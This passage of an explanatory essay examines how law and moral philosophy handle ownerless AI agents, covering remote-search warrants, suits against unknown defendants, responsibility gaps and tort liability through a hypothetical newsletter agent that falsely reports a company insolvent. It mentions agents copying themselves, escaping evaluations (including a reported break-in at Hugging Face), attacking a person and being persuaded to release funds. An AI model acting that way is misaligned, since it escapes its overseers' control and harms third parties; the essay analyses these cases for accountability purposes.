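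The FBI did not ask the owners' permission, and SecurityWeek noted that they did not know about the operation while it was under way. In the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* warrant, an agent told the court that early publicity might prompt the hackers to change the malware, so the judge could delay notice until 11 January 2025. The FBI would then notify internet providers and ask them to tell their customers.

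PlugX had a known maker, Mustang Panda, but arresting every member of the group would not have removed any copies of the worm. This is what Hu and Rong call an incapacitation gap. The authorities could still remove copies because the worm accepted commands from its old address and the law let them act on the infected machines without involving its maker.

Anyone else with $7, including criminals, could have bought the address and sent the infected computers new commands. An abandoned AI agent might have the same weakness if it loads its instructions from a web address whose registration lapses.

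### Remote searches under Rule 41

The FBI relied on Rule 41 of the US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Judges could traditionally authorise searches only within their own districts, with a few exceptions. This limit worked poorly for a botnet with victims in every state. Since December 2016, Rule 41(b)(6) has allowed judges to authorise remote searches outside their districts in two situations.

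- Under part (A), someone has used technology to conceal where the computer or data is.
- Under part (B), the investigation concerns a particular computer crime, damage to protected computers, and the damaged computers are in five or more districts.

Neither part requires a suspect's name. The PlugX affidavit described the target computers as those in the United States that contacted one specified address. Each warrant lasted 14 days, after which the FBI had to return to court to continue.

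The rule lets officers search computers and seize or copy data, but does not mention deletion. The FBI treated deleting PlugX as a way of seizing it, and judges accepted this. Courts have had few chances to examine this reading, because nobody argues the other side when a judge considers a warrant application, and owners who learn weeks later that a worm has been removed have little reason to sue.

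The same rule has supported more intrusive operations. In 2021 the FBI sought a warrant to uninstall hackers' backdoors from Microsoft Exchange email servers (US Department of Justice, 2021). Another application, the Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, concerned routers in homes and small offices. To dismantle the Qakbot botnet in 2023, the FBI placed its own software on infected computers. Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely* (2023) objected that the FBI did so without telling the owners.

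The American Civil Liberties Union objected before the rule changed, telling its drafters that remote searches involve hacking into people's computers, or tricking them into installing surveillance software, and can expose any private information stored there. The PlugX warrant avoided much of this danger by prohibiting the FBI from copying any computer's contents. A judge authorising a search for an AI agent might find such a limit harder to set, since the agent's memory could contain its customers' messages.

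### Legal action without a named defendant

A warrant is only one way to act when nobody knows who is responsible.

| Instrument | Does it need a named defendant? | What it needs instead | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-search warrant | No | Evidence of a crime and a description of the machines | A search, and in practice deletion |
| Civil suit against unnamed defendants | No, but there must be a defendant | A legal claim and a way to deliver the papers | Orders against the defendants, and often against hosts or token issuers |
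| Action against property | No | Identifiable property with a link to wrongdoing | Transfer of ownership |
| Seizure of a domain or crypto-assets | No | A warrant or court order, and someone able to carry it out | Loss of a web address or money |
| Order to a host under EU law | No | Illegal content at a known location | Removal of the content |

In a civil suit, the claimant still has to give the defendants a fair chance to learn of the case. According to the Coreflood memorandum, the government emailed the complaint to the last known address of each of the 13 defendants the day after it seized the servers. It later sent paper copies, except to addresses it knew were false, and published everything online, but none of the defendants responded.

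When a defendant's only known address is a cryptocurrency wallet, some courts have allowed lawyers to deliver court papers by sending a token to the wallet. Hackers stole nearly $8 million from the exchange LCX in January 2022, and investigators traced part of the money to an Ethereum wallet. A New York court let LCX's lawyers send that wallet a token with a link to the papers. An English court allowed a similar method the same year in *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*.

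The token only delivered the court papers. LCX's money stopped moving because the court ordered a freeze and the stablecoin's issuer carried it out. It is also doubtful whether a token sent to an ownerless agent would notify anyone. The court has to believe the method is likely to reach the defendant, and if the only key is inside a trusted execution environment, whoever launched the agent might never look at the wallet again.

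An action against property avoids this difficulty by making the property the defendant. Courts developed this approach partly for ships, which a creditor could seize in port while the owner was overseas. In *United States v. 280 Virtual Currency Accounts* (2020), the defendants were accounts that prosecutors linked to North Korean hackers. The government must notify people who may have a claim, and it can win by default if nobody comes forward. *Van Loon* probably doesn't prevent such an action when the property is coins in a wallet.

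A court judgment does not by itself transfer cryptocurrency. In 2021 the FBI recovered about 63.7 bitcoin that Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, had paid to hackers, but only because it had obtained the private key that controlled the coins. A stablecoin's issuer can freeze it without the holder's key. A domain is easier to seize than bitcoin because the company that runs its top-level domain, such as .com, can redirect it.

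Under Article 9 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host that receives an order to act against illegal content must tell the authority whether and when it complied. The order must cite its legal basis, explain why the content is illegal and identify where it is, for example by its exact web address. The power to issue such orders has to come from another EU or national law, not from Article 9 itself. Article 9 suits a single defamatory post better than a running program, because most of the program's output may be lawful.

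### When the machine is in another country

An agent may run on a computer in Brazil, harm someone in Germany and pay people in Singapore. Each country can apply some of its laws to events that affect it, but it generally may not send officers to enforce them in another country without that country's permission. Many governments and lawyers apply the same rule to police who access foreign computers remotely, though they disagree about how much interference breaks it. The FBI's PlugX warrants covered only computers in the United States.

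Money held on a blockchain has no obvious location. In *Ion Science v Persons Unknown* (2020), the English High Court treated bitcoin as located where its owner was domiciled. That test gives no answer if nobody can say who owns the coins, or if the owner is dead.

A victim's government can ask the host's government to act. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters, finding that Albania must have known of the mines and had failed to warn the ships. The court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts against the rights of other states.

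Governments disagree about whether this is a binding duty online or only a standard they should try to meet. Either way, it depends on what the state knows, and Brazil could hardly know what was running inside a TEE in someone's spare room. The duty also protects the rights of states, so one false post about a private company probably wouldn't trigger it.

### The comparison with stateless ships

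The law of the sea is one possible model for AI systems that nobody is responsible for. Every ship is supposed to have the nationality of one state, which is responsible for controlling it. Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows any state's warship to board a ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it has no nationality. A similar rule for AI would let any state interrupt a system that has no identifiable principal.

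The high seas belong to no state, so boarding a ship there does not intrude on any state's territory. A server, however, is nearly always in some state's territory, and even a computer on a satellite falls under the authority of the state that registered the satellite. An ownerless agent is therefore less like a ship on the high seas than like a car abandoned on a city street, which the local authorities can tow away but another country's police can't.

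An agent with no owner still usually runs on a machine that belongs to someone with rights. Foreign officials who disabled that machine might interrupt other customers' work, and its owner could reasonably ask their own government for protection.

Ships must also carry papers showing their nationality, which a boarding party can check. AI agents have no general register, so an agent with no known principal is not suspicious for that reason alone. Even at sea, states disagree about what a state may do after boarding a ship. The United States claims the power to prosecute people found on stateless ships, but others argue that a state needs some further connection to the crime.

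States could still agree by treaty to let one another disable certain systems, but they would have to accept in advance that foreign officials might interfere with computers on their territory. The PlugX case suggests this would be difficult. Most of the countries that asked for records of infected networks did not remove the worm, even though it was plainly harmful and they had a ready-made tool and control over which networks to clean.

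### Do AI laws provide a power to halt an agent?

Laws written for AI do little to fill the gap. The EU's AI Act, whose obligations began to apply in stages in 2025, comes closest. It lets national authorities order an operator, such as the system's provider or deployer, to correct or withdraw a dangerous system. If the operator does nothing, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system on the national market. EU product-safety rules also let authorities require online services to block access to a website in some serious cases.

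An EU authority might be able to act against a dangerous system after its provider has disappeared, but the AI Act doesn't expressly authorize it to enter a host's machine and end a running program. Taking a product off the market also does little to stop a copy that is already running and doesn't depend on sales.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek fines. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and lets a minister order AI businesses to stop or correct violations. Both laws work by regulating businesses, and neither gives an authority clear power to halt a system that has no responsible business.

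Ordinary police law may be more useful. German police can sometimes remove a danger themselves when they cannot reach the person responsible in time, which is the basis on which they tow some cars. A legislative proposal published by the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, would give the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the Federal Police clear powers to avert cyberattacks. Such powers could apply to an agent attacking computers, whether or not it had a provider, but probably not to one that only published false statements.

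### What the manufacturer could do

If the manufacturer that the newsletter agent called insolvent can find the host, it can simply ask the host to switch off the machine. The host may do so without a court order, whether or not the machine has a TEE.

If the host refuses, the manufacturer will need to go to court. In an EU country, it could ask for an order requiring the platform to remove the false post. An order requiring the host to shut down the whole program would be harder to justify if the agent's other reports were accurate.

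Freezing the agent's money may also be difficult. LCX was trying to recover its own stolen coins, whereas the manufacturer only has a claim for damages. In *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts generally cannot freeze a defendant's unrelated assets before judgment in a case that is only about money owed. English courts can freeze such assets if the claimant has a good arguable case and there is a real risk that the money will disappear.

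Rule 41 would not help because a private company cannot apply for a search warrant, a false report is not damage to a computer, and the host rented out its machine willingly. If the agent had instead broken into computers in five or more U.S. judicial districts and copied itself there, the FBI could use the same kind of warrant it used against PlugX.

A court would still need a technical way to interrupt the software. Coreflood, Emotet and PlugX all received commands from servers that the authorities could seize or imitate, but the newsletter agent may not accept commands from anyone. Agents do read messages from strangers, and a player once persuaded the AI agent Freysa to release its prize, but a court would be unwise to depend on persuasion.

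Whoever acts also has to decide when to reveal the case. Sending the agent a token that links to the court papers could alert it before anyone froze its wallet, and it might move its money within minutes. The manufacturer's lawyers would do better to ask for the freeze in secret and serve the papers afterwards, much as the government did with Coreflood.

If the software can rent a new machine, an order that names only the present host will soon be out of date. English courts have dealt with a similar problem with pirate websites by letting copyright owners add new addresses to a blocking order without returning to court. But those orders bind a few large internet providers known in advance, whereas the newsletter agent's next host could be anyone with a spare computer.

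## Is anyone morally responsible when nobody is in control?

If the manufacturer finds the newsletter agent's host and the host switches the machine off, the false reports stop, but the manufacturer may still want to know who wronged it. A person is morally responsible for a harm if others can fairly blame them for it or demand an explanation from them. Moral responsibility is separate from negligence and strict liability, the rules courts use to make people pay.

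### The argument for a responsibility gap

The modern debate began in 2004, when Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause. With an ordinary machine, the maker tells the operator how the machine will behave, and the operator takes over control. People blame someone who burns down their own house with a candle, but they blame the maker if the candle explodes, because candles don't normally explode.

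A machine that learns on the job breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagines lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower and one day leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Nobody programmed the lifts to do that. They learn by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how they work. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

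1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Nobody has that control or knowledge over some of the things a learning machine does.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for those things.

Matthias already considered software agents. They act outside their creator's "observation horizon", so the creator may not learn of a fault until long after it happens.

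Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He argues that the more autonomous the machine is, the less its decision can be attributed to the programmer or the commanding officer, yet it is hard to see how anyone could hold the machine responsible. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and will have to find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

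### Many hands and four kinds of gap

Responsibility could be hard to assign long before machines could learn. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about the "problem of many hands", which arises when many officials contribute to one result. If one official ignored a warning about a bridge, another cut the inspection budget and a third signed the permit, all three may be responsible for its collapse, but nobody can say how much blame each deserves.

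In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI makes this old problem worse and that "responsibility gap" covers at least four different problems.

- *Culpability*: nobody deserves blame, as when an automated car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- *Moral accountability*: people cannot explain their actions to one another, like a doctor who cannot tell a patient why the software reached its diagnosis.
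- *Public accountability*: officials cannot explain a decision to the public, perhaps because it came from a private contractor's system.
- *Active responsibility*: the people who build or use a system are not aware enough, able enough or motivated enough to prevent it from doing harm.

Ownerless systems are especially prone to the last of these, because nobody sees it as their job to look after them. That can be true even if someone is clearly to blame for launching the system.

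### Is the responsible person absent or only hidden?

The arguments so far assume that some human was involved. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong make the stronger claim that with decentralised AI "the category of responsible agent is absent". They call the result an "orphaned agent". In their extreme case, someone launches an agent under a pseudonym, using a model that unknown people have modified, and the agent pays for its own computing power on a permissionless network.

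But a pseudonym belongs to a person, and people modified the model, even if we don't know who they are. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the AI agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, was just as responsible before coming forward as afterwards. Hu and Rong define their gap as the lack of an *identifiable* agent, but then treat it as the lack of any agent.

The difference matters morally, even if it may not matter much to a regulator with nobody to contact. If the launcher exists, it makes sense for victims to keep looking and to demand an explanation, even ten years later. Hu and Rong also rely on human responsibility in their own proposals, holding protocol designers and standards bodies morally responsible for the values they build into their systems.

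*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) recommends replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". This usefully separates what people don't know from what they cannot control. When the person who launched an AI system is hiding, the problem seems to be mostly one of knowledge.

### Giving up control can be the wrong

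A launcher who is found could still use Matthias's argument as a defence, because they had no control over the newsletter agent when it called the manufacturer insolvent and had never heard of the manufacturer.

If a driver jumped out of a moving car on a busy street and the car hit a pedestrian, people would blame the driver, even though the driver no longer controlled the car and could not have predicted whom it would hit. They would do so because the driver was in control when they jumped and knew that an empty car was likely to hurt someone. A person can therefore be responsible for a harm if they had control earlier and foresaw the kind of harm, even if they did not foresee the details.

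Matthias does not accept that statistical knowledge is enough to make someone responsible. He writes that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will make no errors. That is true, but people often deserve blame for taking a risk without knowing whom it will harm. Matthias comes close to accepting this in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* lifts without proper warning of the dangers, though he adds that there may have been no safer kind to sell. Someone who deliberately throws away the only means of stopping an agent can rarely claim that there was no safer option, because an agent that writes newsletters, for example, works just as well with an off switch.

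Sparrow's argument also implies that a human is responsible. He compares autonomous weapons with landmines, whose users leave it to chance who dies. If it is wrong to deploy a weapon because nobody will be responsible for the deaths, then whoever deploys it has done something wrong. Responsibility also probably does not pass from one agent to another as he suggests. A person who hires a killer is responsible for the murder even though the killer freely chose to commit it.

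Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, either the harm is blameless or the blame falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They argue that the real problem is building machines that carry more risk than is morally acceptable.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who worry about these gaps to say when they arise and why they would matter. A gap is hard to find when somebody has launched an agent and deliberately cut ties with it, because that person can be asked to defend that choice.

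How much blame people deserve for releasing such a system depends on the risk and on their reasons. Someone who releases an agent that posts weather data, with a month's rent in its wallet, deserves little. Some of the developers whom Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed gave up control to prove to depositors that nobody had left a backdoor. That may be a good reason with respect to the depositors, who chose to take part, but the manufacturer never agreed to anything.

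### Copies of copies

According to Hu and Rong, agents on Spore.fun had offspring when the market value of their token passed a threshold, and the offspring differed randomly from their parents in traits such as how often they posted. Hu and Rong report five generations, and the person who launched the first agent could hardly have predicted what a fifth-generation agent would do.

People don't usually blame parents for the crimes of their adult children, because the children are responsible for themselves. If software cannot be responsible, no responsible party comes between the person who launches a program and the actions of its copies, even after five generations.

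A launcher can also foresee that a growing family of agents is more dangerous than one agent. Suppose each agent makes two copies and this continues for five generations. The family then has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 members. If each has a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is:

$$1 - 0.99^{63} \approx 0.47$$

A person could be reasonable to accept a 1 per cent risk but reckless to accept a 47 per cent risk. Someone who launched the agent with no reason to think it could copy itself has a much better excuse.

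### A crowd of small contributors

Suppose a thousand people each buy a few dollars' worth of an agent's token for fun. Together they push the token's value over the threshold at which the agent copies itself, and the copy defrauds a pensioner. No buyer decided to create the copy, and the agent would still have made it without any single buyer's purchase.

If the buyers knew that earlier copies had defrauded people, they share the blame, and the difficulty is dividing it among so many people (the "problem of many hands"). If they had no reason to suspect fraud, they are probably blameless. But whoever wrote the rule that creates a new agent when the price rises still contributed significantly to the harm. There is a real gap in culpability only if that person also had good reason to think the rule harmless.

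### An owner who died

An owner who supervised an agent carefully and died suddenly did not abandon it. But everyone knows they will die, so someone who gives an agent enough money to run for five years and keeps the only key should tell somebody that it exists and how to stop it.

An owner who died without arranging for someone else to take control of the system may deserve blame but can no longer explain, apologise or repair the damage. Nobody can then answer to the victim for the harm, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a gap in moral accountability. If the owner had given a friend a spare key but both died in the same accident, there may also be nobody to blame.

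The heirs are not to blame for what the agent did before they knew about it. Once they learn that it is running and have the key, they have a duty to deal with it.

### An escape despite reasonable care

Matthias gives an example of a loss for which nobody is responsible. A NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Society accepts the loss and pays for it. An agent's escape from a careful laboratory could be a similar accident, except that it may harm people who had nothing to do with the laboratory.

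In a doctoral thesis on autonomous systems, Porter (2021) identifies unforeseen harms as the difficulty for the common-sense view that humans are responsible. But a laboratory may fail to foresee a harm it should have foreseen. Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no laboratory can easily claim that it could not have imagined agents breaking out of an evaluation, and every further incident weakens that excuse.

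Philosophers disagree about whether an escape that is nobody's fault leaves a responsibility gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that it does not, because nobody deserves the blame that is supposedly missing. Königs doubts that such a gap would be a problem even if it existed. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved makes no sense.

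Part of this dispute is about the meaning of the word "gap", but the practical concerns that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise do not depend on how the word is defined. If people can regularly escape blame, they have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and angry people may look for a scapegoat.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

If a dog's sound, well-fitted lead snaps and the dog bites a postman, an owner who says "it wasn't my fault" and walks away has behaved badly, even if it really wasn't their fault. People expect the owner to stay, help and probably pay.

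The philosopher Trystan Goetze explains cases like this with what he calls moral entanglement, a connection to another's actions close enough that one should take responsibility for them. Taking responsibility can mean accepting fault, taking on obligations, or carrying them out, and which is appropriate depends on how closely the person is entangled with what happened. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong suggest that the idea might apply to people who have no day-to-day control over an agent.

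A laboratory whose agent escaped despite every reasonable precaution would have a duty to warn the public, help find the copies and repair some of the damage. The publisher of an open-weight model that a stranger used to build an agent has a weaker connection to that agent and probably owes the public less.

People can also accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could give a "blank check" for whatever a military robot does. An ownerless agent usually has no such volunteer, and the promise would be of little use after a volunteer died.

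### Blaming whoever is nearest

The search for someone to blame can also end with the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, this person protects the system and the company behind it by absorbing the blame.

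Hu and Rong argue that fully decentralised systems have no human near enough to play this role. But such a system still has a host, and it may have a volunteer who maintains its open-source harness or a stranger who once sent it money. With the launcher in hiding, these may be the only people the victim can identify. A host who comes forward to switch off the newsletter agent could easily become the target of the manufacturer's anger, which would discourage other hosts from helping.

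### Hosts who profit without looking

Some hosts deserve blame. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong ask how a host could be accountable for behaviour it cannot observe inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

But the host chose to offer a sealed machine and earns money from it. Offering one is not wrong in itself, because a hospital may want to process patient records where no host can read them. A landlord likewise does nothing wrong by staying out of a tenant's bedroom. But a landlord who advertises that he will never ask questions, charges double for it and refuses to take calls from the neighbours is at least partly responsible for the harm his tenants do to those neighbours.

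Ignorance therefore excuses a host only if the host has not arranged to stay ignorant. A host also loses that excuse once it receives a credible complaint. If the manufacturer shows a host that its rent comes from the newsletter agent's wallet, and the host keeps taking the money, the host shares the blame for later false reports, though not for the original one. Hosts need not obey every complaint, since some will be mistaken or malicious, but they should look into serious ones.

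The company or group that runs a compute network may bear more responsibility than someone renting out a computer in a spare room, because it sets the rules for thousands of hosts and can see patterns of complaints that no single host would notice.

### Real gaps and problems of proof

| Case | Who may deserve blame | What the victim lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Someone hides after releasing a risky agent | The launcher | Proof of who it was |
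| A distant copy does harm | The launcher, if copying was foreseeable | Proof of where the copy came from |
| Token buyers unknowingly trigger a new agent | The author of the rule, if the risk was foreseeable | Possibly anyone to blame |
| The owner died without making arrangements | The owner | Anyone who can answer |
| The owner died after making sensible arrangements | Nobody | Anyone to blame or to answer |
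| The agent escaped despite reasonable care | Nobody | Anyone to blame, though its owner can still help |
| The host ignored a credible complaint | The host, for later harm | Proof that the host knew |

The manufacturer may be unable to tell which of these cases it faces, because the newsletter agent's launcher could be silent in several of them.

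## Which people and companies can a court hold liable?

To recover its loss, the manufacturer needs a defendant, a legal rule that makes that defendant pay for this kind of loss, and enough evidence to satisfy a court. It does not have to settle who deserves blame before it sues. The possible defendants are whoever launched the newsletter agent, the developers of its software, the publisher of its model, its host, its funders and anyone who takes its profits. Nobody can sue the agent itself, so US courts have to attribute what it does to some person or company, as a law-firm article on Mondaq explains.

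### Claims that need no contract

The manufacturer has no contract with any of these people, but it can still sue in *tort*, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and defamation, because people owe tort duties even to strangers. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposed snail in it. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the maker could owe her a duty of care. Under a similar general rule in California, people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care in managing their property, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025).

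An ownerless system has no counterparty, but this protects the people behind it only from contract claims.

To win a negligence case in California, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. The manufacturer's difficulty is the kind of damage it suffered. Nobody was hurt and nothing broke, and courts in many countries rarely award compensation in negligence for purely financial losses. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023) explains the main Californian exception, for claimants who have a "special relationship" with the defendant. Judges weigh six factors:

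- whether the defendant meant the transaction to affect the claimant;
- how foreseeable the harm was;
- how certain it is that the claimant suffered harm;
- how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to it;
- how blameworthy that conduct was;
- whether liability would help to prevent future harm.

The manufacturer could make a reasonable case on most of these, since the launcher told the agent to write about small companies, and a company falsely reported to be insolvent will predictably lose business. But the claimants in *Sarcuni* were customers who had deposited money with the service, whereas the manufacturer had no dealings with the newsletter.

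Defamation is a better claim for the manufacturer because it protects reputations. In England, a company has to show serious financial loss, and two large lost orders might well be enough. In the United States, a private claimant generally has to show at least that the defendant was careless about the truth. Germany's civil code specifically covers false statements that endanger someone's credit, and it applies to people who should have known the statement was false.

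In 2024 the regional court in Kiel, Germany, held the operator of a business information website responsible for wrongly reporting that a company was about to be removed from the commercial register for lack of assets. The operator blamed an error in an automated process, but the court reasoned that the operator had chosen to publish using that process.

### The person who launched it

Whoever launched the agent is the obvious defendant, because they chose its instructions, gave it a way to publish and stopped watching it. To win, the manufacturer would have to prove who launched the agent, that the post was false and damaging, and, in most places, that the launcher was careless.

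An influential American test of carelessness comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which concerned a barge that broke loose and sank while the man who should have been looking after it was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was negligent if the burden of a precaution, $B$, was less than the probability of harm, $P$, multiplied by the size of the loss, $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

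Suppose giving a friend a way to stop the agent would cost the launcher $300 and would remove a 2 per cent chance of a $100,000 loss. The expected loss of $2,000 exceeds the cost of the precaution, so failing to take it is negligent.

The manufacturer also has to prove that the launcher's carelessness caused its loss. A friend who could switch the agent off would not have prevented a false post that nobody expected, but could have prevented later ones. The manufacturer would have a stronger argument that the launcher was careless to let the agent publish unchecked claims about real companies.

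Someone who creates a continuing risk can also have a duty to deal with it later, even if creating it was not wrong. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, states this duty for risks of physical harm, so it would help a person injured by an abandoned agent that controlled machinery more than it would help the manufacturer.

In California, the launcher cannot defend a civil claim by arguing that the agent autonomously caused the harm. Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, signed in October 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, denies that defense to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) linked the law to cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves.

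The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants in Californian courts can no longer use the simplest version of Matthias's argument about learning machines, but they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause. The newsletter agent's launcher would struggle to argue that a false report was unforeseeable, because language models are well known for stating falsehoods confidently. A launcher whose weather agent learned to break into computers would have a better chance with that argument.

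Courts have begun to reject attempts to blame software. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

AI companies have won some cases, however. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled against the radio host Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed it, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes. The newsletter agent, by contrast, published its claim publicly, and the manufacturer's suppliers believed it.

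In both cases, a company was willing to appear in court. No known ruling from 2025 or 2026 concerns an autonomous agent whose launcher had disappeared.

If the launcher has died, the manufacturer can sue the estate for most torts. Defamation is an exception in England, where the claim ends when either party dies. In California the claim can continue, but the claimant generally has only one year from the death to sue. An agent could easily keep running for more than a year after its launcher dies without anyone noticing.

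### Dangerous things and escaped animals

Under *strict liability*, a defendant has to pay even if they took every reasonable precaution. The classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine. The courts held that anyone who brings something onto their land that is likely to do damage if it escapes must keep it in at their own risk.

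A company that loses orders because an AI agent escaped from a laboratory's servers is unlikely to recover its losses under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence. The English rule in Rylands v Fletcher covers dangerous things that escape from someone's land, which resembles an agent's escape, but courts have confined it to unusual uses of land that damage a neighbour's land. American courts apply a related rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, again mainly for physical harm.

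The law on animals is a closer match for an abandoned agent. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species is liable for damage it causes, whether or not the keeper was careless. A keeper who loses or abandons the animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one. But a person who takes in a stray to stop it from doing damage, or to return it to its owner, does not become its keeper just by doing so.

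The Act does not apply to software, but under similar rules for agents, launchers could not escape liability by abandoning an agent, and a host who isolated an agent to protect others would not become liable for it. Legislators would still have to decide which agents to treat like tigers and which to treat like dogs, whose keepers are strictly liable only in certain circumstances, for example if they knew that the dog was dangerous. It would be reasonable to treat agents that can copy themselves to other people's machines like tigers.

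### Authors of software and publishers of models

People who launch agents often hide their identities, but people who write harnesses tend to use their real names, and the publisher of an open-weight model may be a large, wealthy company. A negligence claim against either the harness writer or the publisher is difficult to win. The claimant has to show that the defendant should have foreseen this kind of misuse and taken precautions against it, and the defendant can answer that a stranger chose to assemble the agent, give it money and leave it unsupervised.

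Product liability avoids some of these difficulties. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even without proof of carelessness. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones.

Software is a product under the directive, even if it runs on a remote server. According to a recital, developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, but information is not a product. So the program that wrote the false report about the manufacturer can be a product, but the report itself is not.

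A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the directive requires the court to presume that defect or link unless the defendant proves otherwise.

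The manufacturer cannot claim for its two lost orders under the directive, which compensates only human beings. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and the loss of non-professional data. A family could claim, for example, if an agent broke into their home computer and deleted their photographs.

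#### Keeping or giving up control

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. They lose this defence if the defect came from software within their control, or from their failure to supply a safety update. Under the directive, a manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control.

A developer who gives up all access has a better defence against claims about later defects than one who keeps it. This rewards developers for giving up control, as the *Van Loon* ruling on Tornado Cash did. But a claimant could argue that an agent with no off switch was defective by design, because it already lacked one when it was released.

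Time limits create another problem for long-lived agents. A victim has three years to sue after learning, or having reason to learn, about the damage, the defect and the identity of someone liable, so a launcher cannot wait out this period by hiding. But the right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product entered the market or service. If an agent started running in January 2027 and injured someone in February 2037, the right would have expired before the injury. The ten years can restart when somebody puts a substantially modified product into service, but it is unclear whether a change the agent made to itself would count.

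#### Free and open-source software

The directive does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. This exclusion protects a volunteer who publishes a harness, but not a launcher who builds that harness into a paid newsletter, because the directive counts as a manufacturer anyone who develops a product for their own use, or who substantially modifies one and puts it into commercial service.

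It is harder to hold a company liable if it gives its model away. Supplying free software can still be a commercial activity, and IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that it sometimes is when users provide personal data in exchange. A claimant might argue that a company publishes free models to attract customers to its paid services. But the publisher could answer that its model was only a component and that the defect lay in the launcher's design. For example, a model that sometimes makes things up is much less dangerous in a program that shows its drafts to an editor.

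Sometimes even an agent's users cannot tell which component failed. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, considers agents that choose and hire other companies' agents while they work. Suppose the newsletter agent had bought its information from a second agent, which had used a third to search company records. California's new law stops all three developers from blaming the AI, but it does not determine how to divide the loss. Unless somebody recorded what passed between the agents, the manufacturer may not be able to prove which one introduced the error.

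*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes the same difficulty in services that combine software from several companies, where each company may see little of the chain beyond its own part.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so the manufacturer has to rely on national tort law.

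### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

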